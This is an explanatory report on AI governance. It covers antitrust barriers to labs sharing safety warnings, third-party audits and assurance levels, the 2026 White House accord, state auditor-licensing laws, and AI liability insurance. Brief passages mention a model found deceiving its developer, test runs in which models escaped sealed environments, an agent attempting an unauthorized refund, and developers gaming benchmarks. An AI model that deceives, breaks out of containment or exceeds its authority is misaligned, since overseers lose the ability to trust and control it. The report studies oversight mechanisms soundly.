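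One expert objected that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful. Labs that jointly slowed down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

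In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose structured safety talks instead. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The main argument against guidance is that it binds too few people. It also cannot legalise cooperation that the law now forbids, some of which could be useful. Just Security gives the example of models with advanced hacking skills. If each lab at first gives access only to trusted partners, others have less chance to copy those skills through distillation. But this precaution fails if one lab sells a comparable model to everyone, so the labs would have to coordinate, and a court could treat that coordination as a restriction of output.

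The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would protect companies when they exchange information or assistance about listed AI security risks, and when they agree to delay or limit a model to reduce those risks. These risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, theft or distillation by countries such as China, and AI that escapes human oversight.

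The bill sets several conditions:

- A company that someone sues must prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial.
- A recipient must use the information for security and have internal controls that limit other uses.
- The information-sharing protection does not allow price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.
- Companies must notify the Justice Department in writing before they begin a joint delay. The department can ask a court to stop conduct that is likely to increase the risks overall.

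These conditions exclude some useful warnings. The deception that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra might qualify as a threat to oversight, but a model's tendency to write wrong doses in patients' letters probably would not. Labs might also struggle to prove that they fight distillation almost purely for security, since distillation also takes customers from them.

The joint-delay provision is looser because the bill requires notice but no approval or waiting period. Companies could notify the department one day and start the delay the next. The notice would stay secret, so subscribers might never learn why a better model had not appeared. Just Security calls abuse highly unlikely, but its contributors developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.

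The case is stronger for protecting technical warnings than for protecting joint delays. Congress has already exempted similar exchanges about cyberattacks, and most criticism in autumn 2026 concerned a slowdown. Congress could pass the bill's information-sharing provision alone and deal separately with joint limits on capability, which OpenAI's leaders proposed in November.

It is unclear how many more warnings such a law would produce. The evidence that antitrust fears keep labs silent comes mainly from the labs, their employees and supporters of the bill, and Just Security concedes that rivalry also plays a part. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which supports the bill, says companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), but they would still have no duty to speak.

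### When a warning becomes evidence

A lab that warns five competitors about a flaw also creates a dated record of what it knew. If the flaw later injures a patient, the family can ask a court for that record. Legal privilege keeps confidential communications between a company and its lawyers out of court, but the company can lose it by showing them to outsiders. The 2015 Act reduces this risk for the cyber information it covers. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists safeguards against losing privilege, limits on liability for sharing, and an exemption from public records requests.

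Operators of essential services used to have further protection when they met officials. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let executives discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Fifteen months after dismantling CIPAC, the Department of Homeland Security replaced it with ANCHOR-CI, which restores the meetings but not the liability protections. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, says industry leaders had counted on those protections to talk candidly about vulnerabilities. A hospital that found hidden instructions in its referral letters could describe the attack at an ANCHOR-CI meeting, but its lawyers might not let it admit how many patients got a wrong dose.

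The FTC's investigation of AI companies may have a similar effect. The agency's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI concern possible consumer protection violations and seek documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a private warning that contradicts a company's public claims would be valuable evidence.

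A cautious lawyer might now advise engineers to describe a flaw without mentioning when the company found it or which safeguards failed. Other labs need those details to judge whether their own safeguards would have worked. The investigation could plausibly make developers less candid, but none has publicly said that it shares less as a result.

Confidentiality also harms people who need the information. Australians know how OpenAI handled the Medicare breach largely because their government released the correspondence. Injured patients need evidence to win compensation, and customers need to know if a company misled them about safety. If a company could make its records unusable in court by sending them to a competitor, it would have a reason to share its most damaging documents just to keep them out of court.

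### Designing a channel that lawyers can approve

A neutral recipient can remove commercial details from a warning before competitors see it. The Frontier Model Forum could do this for its members, but not for SpaceXAI or smaller developers. Sending messages through a third party does not make an agreement on release dates legal, so the recipient also has to refuse some kinds of information.

Sharing data in anonymised form works better for statistics than for urgent warnings. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF proposes safe harbours for data that companies have aggregated, anonymised or delayed. It would start by restoring a 1996 health care rule that protected certain third-party surveys if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five providers. Labs could publish their typical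 time to fix a jailbreak under similar conditions. The details of a working jailbreak, however, lose much of their value in three months, and averaging them with the details of others would make them useless.

Lawyers could approve in advance a standard form for urgent warnings. It would have fields for the flaw, the test that exposes it, the affected models and any known fix, but none for prices, customers or launch dates. Engineers could send a completed form at once and consult a lawyer only about anything that did not fit. This would save the most time for small companies, which have the fewest lawyers.

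A safe harbour can protect a lab for reporting an incident without excusing the incident itself. If a lab reports that its model changed patients' doses, a regulator could not penalise it for sending the report or use the report as evidence against it. The regulator could still investigate using the lab's logs and the hospital's records, and patients could still sue. Aviation's limited immunity goes further and waives some penalties.

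The hardest choice is whether a regulator may use a company's incident report to find other evidence. Some lawyers will still advise companies not to report if the law allows this. But under a ban, a company could report early to obstruct an investigation, because the regulator would have to prove that it found all later evidence independently. A law could forbid such use for near misses, where candour matters most and nobody needs compensation, and allow it when people have been hurt or the company has hidden what it knew.

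## Outside auditors and evaluators

Much of the evidence on how well a developer manages its risks is confidential, for the same legal and commercial reasons that keep warnings private. An outside auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, examine the evidence and publish a conclusion that customers and officials can use without seeing the evidence themselves. Investors have relied on auditors of company accounts in this way since the nineteenth century, though some audits have proved unreliable.

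### Testing, auditing and certifying

Suppose that, after the incidents of summer 2026, a developer promises that its staff will confirm before every cybersecurity test that the model cannot reach the internet. An evaluator would test the model, for example by seeing whether it tries to break out of a sealed environment. An auditor would examine whether the company's staff make the check and whether the check works. A certifier would compare the company's arrangements with a published standard and issue a certificate if they met it.

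A good result from one of these exercises is weak evidence about the others. The model might stay inside its test environment throughout the evaluator's test even though staff skip the check half the time. The company might also be certified against a standard that doesn't cover tests run by contractors.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. Certification is further off because it needs detailed, generally accepted criteria, which frontier AI lacks. Ordinary information security has such criteria, and some leading developers already hire firms to check their compliance with established security standards. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess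 AI systems and would gain from a larger market, so their proposals need checking against evidence from other industries.

### An audit step by step

The auditor and the developer first agree on a scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company and to include misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. In the example, the auditor should include tests that partners build, because all four of Anthropic's incidents came from such tests. If she looks only at tests built in-house, she may correctly report that they are sealed but still mislead readers about the danger.

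Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. It can happen in four ways:

- The auditor examines the best-known model while a riskier internal one goes unexamined.
- The developer changes the filters, tools or instructions around a model, so customers use a different setup from the one she tested.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not.
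- The public service is well protected, but a thief could copy the model's weights from poorly guarded storage.

Next, the auditor needs access. With black-box access, she can only send the model questions and read its answers. With gray-box access, she can also see some of the intermediate steps, such as the model's written reasoning. White-box access includes the weights and internal calculations. In this example, she also needs network settings, test logs and interviews with engineers. To protect its secrets, the developer can have her work on its premises or on devices it controls. It should not watch her tests or train on them, because a model that has seen the questions will do better on them. If the developer withholds something without good reason, she should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

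Before collecting evidence, the auditor writes down what she will test and what counts as failure, so that she cannot change the criteria later. She also has to choose the right kind of evidence. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 test runs had caused an incident. If an auditor had picked 1,000 of those runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 4% (1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1000). Trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment would have been a better test.

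Suppose she finds that staff skipped the check before 3 of 40 sampled tests. The developer may correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, and she records any objections, but she decides what to conclude. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding. Otherwise a developer could avoid a bad result by withholding records.

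The auditor's report sets out the scope, anything she had to leave out, how confident she is, her conclusions and reasoning, and the repairs she recommends. The company's board receives the full version. The public can receive a summary, with her statement that it is fair. Kalkar and colleagues would also give deployers the findings that concern them, so a hospital could learn how a model performs in its setting without receiving the developer's trade secrets.

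The audit continues after the report. Once the developer has changed its procedure, the auditor tests the new procedure and checks that the change has not caused a problem elsewhere.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

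| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of the model; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months | Partial view of the model's workings; detailed safety documents; staff interviews | Problems in areas she did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
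| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | All models and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor in the example would read the written procedure and largely take the developer's word that staff follow it. At AAL-2, she would check the records and ask engineers what they do when rushed. At AAL-4, she could rule out almost any possibility that the developer had run a dangerous test and hidden it from her.

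Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They say the evaluation group METR conducted one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

Stating the level guards against a misunderstanding that has long troubled financial auditing. Auditors promise only reasonable confidence, and audits have a weak record of catching deliberate deception, but many people believe an audit guarantees there was no fraud. Customers may make the same mistake if a developer advertises an AAL-1 audit simply as "independently audited".

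### When a conclusion expires

Suppose an auditor confirms in March that every test environment is sealed. In April, the developer gives its model a tool for fetching software packages from outside those environments. The auditor's conclusion was correct in March but no longer describes how the developer runs its tests.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. Most events that make a developer reopen its own risk assessment, such as a new tool or a serious incident, would also end the auditor's conclusion, as would loosening a safety filter or reaching a fixed expiry date.

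The auditor can learn of these events promptly only if she has continuing access. If she has to negotiate a new contract each time, the developer decides whether she hears about a change. Some parts of the company also need checking more often than others. Management and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. Each release or incident needs its own review, and software has to continuously monitor the deployed model for changes in behavior.

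Similarly, an approved aviation organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must apply to amend its approval. AI developers change their products much more often, and nobody has agreed how large a change must be to invalidate a conclusion. If every small update did so, no conclusion would last a week, but counting only new models would let the software tool in the example escape review.

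Evaluators are far from having continuous access. At the start of 2026, most outside assessments covered a single point in time, and developers sometimes updated a model during an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results.

### Who evaluates developers, and who pays

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation at the start of 2026. METR had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models, had 15 to 20. SecureBio assesses biological risks, Transluce studies models' internal workings, and Irregular, which built the tests behind Anthropic's incidents, specialises in security. Gray Swan and FAR.AI try to defeat models' safeguards. Government institutes also test models.

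Philanthropists and AI developers provide most of the money for outside auditors and evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded in December 2025, has published a minimum standard, AEF-1. Under this standard, evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and their pay does not depend on the results.

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. At the start of 2026, most evaluators had only the access ordinary customers had. A few received models before release, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may worry about being denied access next time. In the 2025 scoring of safety frameworks, none of the 12 developers had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

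Outside evaluators' access to AI developers improved in 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its own AI agents. Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation business.

An evaluator inside the company can see a change on the day it happens, which suits continuous risk management, but may also come to share the company's assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff already move in the same professional and social circles, and report that disputes have begun over what embedded evaluators may publish. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest here too, since they work for evaluation organisations that would prefer a broader market.

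### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later White House statements call SpaceX. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not on the list.

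Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
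3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

These layers resemble the three lines of defence used in banking, with an outside auditor added. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

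The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as continued self-regulation. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken promise as deception, but the accord gives nobody the power to enforce it.

The September text had no dates. On 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the White House published the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

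| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team; appoint an outside auditor; publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls; try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping its commitments |

Companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors would check, so the auditors may at first have only drafts to check. Auditors have no deadline for completing their work, so the board committees may hold their first meetings without any audit results. The auditors could use January to challenge weak draft standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is then partly checking her own work.

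By early December, none of the six companies appeared to have publicly named its auditor. Accenture, which has a partnership with Anthropic, is an obvious candidate to audit it, but Anthropic does not appear to have said that Accenture will do so.

Conventional auditing firms want rules on who may do the work. Desai (2026), the head of the assessment firm Schellman, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*. In Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another working auditor argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Such rules would favour established firms like theirs, but the worry about undercutting is sound, because a company that just needs an auditor by 31 December has little reason to choose a slow and expensive one.

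### Licensed verification organisations

Several US states and members of Congress want a public authority to license independent verification organisations. These expert bodies would check whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and reliability. Kalkar and colleagues reviewed the laws and bills as they stood in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who must have an audit | Who approves the auditors |
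|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
| **Connecticut HB 5222** | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody; a pilot with up to five organisations | Department of Consumer Protection |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Not specified |
| **Ohio HB 628** | Introduced December 2025 | Nobody | State attorney general |
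| **FRONTIER AI Act** (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Department of Commerce |
| **Great American AI Act** (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

California will also require AI auditors to register by 2029, and Virginia has ordered a study of whether verification organisations would be useful.

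California approves auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Illinois requires audits but has no licensing system for auditors. It requires only that they be competent and "financially independent" of frontier developers. Much will depend on whether an auditor paid by the developer counts as independent.

Where audits are voluntary, companies need an incentive to buy one. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This could encourage companies to find their faults early, but it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient verification organisation on the list. Under the Great American AI Act, verification organisations would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Immunity would let a small organisation criticise a rich developer without fear of being sued, but it would also remove one deterrent to careless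 work.

Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks. A hospital that uses a language model to draft letters to patients needs to know whether the letters give wrong doses, and no audit for catastrophic risk would cover that. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to one version of a system in one setting, so that a hospital could not rely on an audit of the same model at a bank.

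Audits of that kind need information from both the deployer and the developer. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside software company for data about its own automated system. When the state auditor asked for the data, the agency could not supply it completely or on time. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose requiring developers to give auditors of deployed systems the information they need.

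Checking every use of every model would require far more auditors than exist, so legislators have some reason to start with the largest developers. Kalkar and colleagues accept that only some systems need an outside check. A bank might need one when it uses a model to screen job applicants, but could do without one when it uses the same model to draft emails.

Licensing can keep out unskilled auditors, but a skilled auditor may still be afraid of losing a client. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect financial auditors. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following checklists and missing larger problems. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, and want auditors to stop depending financially on the companies they audit.

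### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state requires plants that could pollute heavily to submit regular reports from private environmental auditors. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

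Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They left about half of them under the old system and moved the rest, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

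Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests they chose the numbers in advance. Across all the pollutants, roughly three in ten of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. Auditors under the new system made such false reports about 80% less often.

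Average pollution at plants under the new system also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old one. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly only at plants under the new one, so their incentives explain the difference better than their skill or character.

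The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much central payment alone would have achieved. Auditors may have become honest mainly because someone might repeat their measurements. Brundage and colleagues found few other tests of alternative ways to pay auditors.

### A simulated market for AI evaluations

No one has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead simulated a market in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. In each of 40 monthly rounds, six developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. An evaluator publishes the developers' scores on benchmarks (standard tests), and 51 groups of customers choose between the developers. A regulator, investors and the media then react. Language models make the decisions for developers, investors and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules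 do in others.

The main intervention varied how secret the benchmarks were, with five arrangements ranging from fully public to fully private. Developers who know a benchmark's questions can improve their scores without making their models more useful, so the researchers measured the gap between a model's score and how well it served the customers whose needs most resembled the test.

In the runs with language models, replacing public benchmarks with private ones narrowed this gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine.

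Secrecy can backfire because a private test may not measure the same thing as the public one. In an invented example, a public clinical test gives medical knowledge 65% of the marks and reasoning 35%. A model that scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning gets 60.5. If the private version weights the two equally, the same model gets 65, so a hospital would see a better score for a model that knows no more medicine. The simulation's clinical benchmark had this problem. When the researchers kept the weights the same in both versions, the consistent pattern disappeared.

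They also tried letting developers pay the evaluator for up to ten attempts per round, with only the best counted, and for early information about new benchmarks. With ten equally good attempts, luck alone puts the best score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In the real market, Meta similarly tested 27 versions of its models privately on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

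In the two simulated runs with language models, payment slightly widened the gap between scores and usefulness and made the market less concentrated. Two runs are too few to establish either effect, and concentration tended to rise in 30 runs with fixed rules. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses because they chose many of its rules and weights. They have also outlined, but not run, a study of whether audits make developers keep voluntary safety promises, which would bear directly on the accord.

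### Six clients and few auditors

Gujarat had hundreds of plants, instruments to measure smoke, and a legal limit to compare the readings with. The accord covers six companies, few people are qualified to audit them, and each company sets its own standards.

An auditor with so few potential clients would almost inevitably depend on each of them. Rules in other industries treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A specialist that audited only these six companies, for equal fees, would get 16.7% from each. A large consulting firm would easily stay below these limits, but it might hope to sell the same companies other services. Enron, for example, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

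Random assignment would also be less effective if only three organisations could do the work, because each would soon be assigned the same companies again, and past employment or shareholdings might rule one of them out. It would still stop a developer from replacing an auditor who wrote a critical report.

Paying auditors centrally is easier to copy. Six audits at AAL-2 would cost about $6 million at the low end of the estimate, and the companies could pay this into a common fund. Insurers or a regulator could also pay. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any one model, but in January they called for progress away from companies paying their auditors directly by the end of 2026. Under the accord, each company is due to hire its own auditor on December 31, 2026.

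Repeat checks may be the most useful part of the experiment for AI, because they work even with a single client. A second team with the same access could redo part of each audit without the first team knowing which part. The second team would have to come from the same small group of experts, perhaps with help from government testers. Its results would also be harder to interpret than repeat readings from a chimney, which should be nearly identical, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough. Paying auditors extra for agreeing, as in Gujarat's second year, might teach them to guess each other's answers. Repeat checks should therefore start with factual findings, such as whether a test environment was sealed.

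Honest reports must also lead to consequences. The worst polluters in Gujarat reduced their pollution because a regulator could punish them. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so a critical finding will change little unless the directors act on it or someone outside the company learns of it.

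## Insurers

If an auditor finds that a developer's safeguard is weak, an insurer can charge the developer more or refuse cover, even if the developer's board ignores the finding. Insurers pay when a client causes damage, so they also have a financial reason to look for weak safeguards beforehand.

### How an insurer reduces risk

Suppose an insurer covers 200 hospitals that use language models to draft letters to patients. Each hospital sees only its own mistakes, but the insurer sees the claims from all 200 and may notice that most of them involve doses for children. It can then require a second pharmacist to check every letter about a child, send inspectors to see whether this happens, and charge less to hospitals that do it well. If a hospital will not comply, the insurer can decline to renew its policy or, where the contract allows, refuse to pay a claim.

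Some insurers also invest in safety for a whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of US car insurers, which developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, though AIUC did not fund this research.

Insurance can also make people less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's conditions, checks and prices encourage care more than the cover discourages it.

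### What a control is worth

Suppose a bank's AI agent has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. The insurer adds a loading, here 40%, for its costs, its profit and the risk of a bad year, so the premium is $140,000.

The bank could halve the chance by having an employee approve large payments. The expected loss would then be $50,000 and the corresponding premium $70,000. How much the bank saves depends on its insurance:

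| | Yearly cost without the control | Yearly cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 on average | $50,000 on average | $50,000 |
| Insured, but the premium ignores the control | $140,000 | $140,000 | $0 |
| Insured, and the premium reflects the control | $140,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

If the control costs $40,000 a year, an uninsured bank gains from buying it, but an insured bank whose premium ignores the control does not. This is an example of moral hazard. If the control costs $60,000 a year, the only bank that gains from buying it is one whose premium reflects the control.

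A deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays, restores a little of the incentive. With a $2 million deductible, the control would save the bank an average of $5,000 a year even if the premium did not depend on it. To give the bank a strong incentive, the insurer has to know whether the control exists and how well it works.

### When one flaw hits every client

If the insurer has 1,000 such clients with independent risks, it collects $140 million a year and expects about five claims, costing $100 million. Bad years are manageable because the chance of more than 15 claims, which would cost over $300 million, is below 1 in 10,000.

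If all 1,000 clients use the same model and the whole risk comes from one flaw in it, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays $20 billion in one year out of 200 and nothing in the others. That payout equals about 143 years of premiums. The insurer would need the capital in advance, and investors would want a return for putting it at risk. An extra return of 5% a year would cost $1 billion a year, or $1 million per client, about seven times the original premium.

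Even if the shared flaw accounts for only a fifth of each client's risk, the insurer still faces the $20 billion bill on average once every 1,000 years. Trout estimates that $20 billion is also about the most cover a single company can buy, even by combining several policies.

The insurer can limit its exposure by spreading its clients across different models. If four equal groups use four unrelated models, one flaw costs $5 billion. But the insurer first has to find out which model each client uses. Beinsure's *KYND launches AI detection tool for cyber insurance underwriting* (2026) describes a product that searches companies' websites for AI technologies. Such a search could easily miss a drafting tool that only hospital staff see.

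### Cover and exclusions in 2026

For years most business policies did not mention AI, so they could cover AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that insurers are now ending this default coverage, partly because AI can turn one mistake into many claims. For example, a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed.

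In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which cover injury and damage that a business causes to others. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

- The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
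- A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

The broadest form excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. If a model writes a dangerous assembly instruction and an employee approves it, the insurer and the client could disagree over whether the model or the employee caused the harm.

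Nobody seems to know how many insurers use these exclusions. In July a lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but a Verisk executive who had helped write the wording did not know how many insurers had adopted it. In September a think-tank report found that the market was divided and that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

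Some of the most alarming statements about AI exclusions come from people with something to sell. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warns that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

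Other insurers are offering cover. Beazley confirmed in September that its cyber insurance expressly covers losses that AI contributes to (Beinsure, *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage*, 2026). *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that start-ups including AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are competing to provide dedicated AI cover or help insurers price it. But Trout adds that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough insurance for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face. Ordinary policies also exclude many catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure.

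Exclusions affect safety as well as compensation, because an insurer that does not pay for AI losses has little reason to collect data on them or inspect the client's safeguards. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government help for an insurance market that would speed up the use of AI. If wider cover did speed up use, total harm could rise even though each use became safer.

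### AIUC and its standard

AIUC combines insurance with AIUC-1, its standard for the security and reliability of AI agents. It gave an example of how the standard works in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

In the example, an agent tries to issue an unauthorized refund. Under AIUC-1, the company that uses the agent can show that it restricts the agent to approved tools, limits the rate or value of its transactions and records every action. The company may also require human approval for sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority or reach restricted data. The company, not the tester, decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

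Like the proposals for audit conclusions that expire, AIUC's response calls for a new assessment after significant changes, such as a higher transaction limit. If insurers wrote these triggers into their policies, they could adjust the price and conditions of cover in step with the developer's or deployer's risk management cycle.

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, argues that insurance can do for AI what it did for fire safety in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, by rewarding careful builders and penalising reckless ones. This is the company's case for its own product, and claims data would be needed to show whether agents that meet AIUC-1 cause fewer losses.

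AIUC raises some of the same questions about independence as outside auditors do, because its founders have close ties to the field. Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani sits on the board of METR. Paying for accidents gives a company a reason to certify agents strictly, but only to the extent that it bears the losses itself.

### Boilers and reactors

Exploding steam boilers killed many people in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors regularly checked each boiler for faults such as corrosion and blocked safety valves.

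Boilers suited this approach because periodic inspections could catch many of the dangerous faults, which usually developed slowly. An explosion at one factory did not make one at the next more likely. AI models, by contrast, can change overnight, and thousands of clients may share the same hidden fault. Boiler explosions did become rarer, but steel, engineering codes and state laws also improved, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed to the decline.

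Nuclear risk resembles catastrophic AI risk more closely, because accidents are rare and potentially enormous. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide it alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance, directed legal claims to them and provided government backing for losses above the insured amount. Insurers combined their capital in a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Since a 1975 amendment, operators of other reactors have had to contribute if losses from an accident exceed the responsible operator's insurance, which gives each operator a stake in the others' safety.

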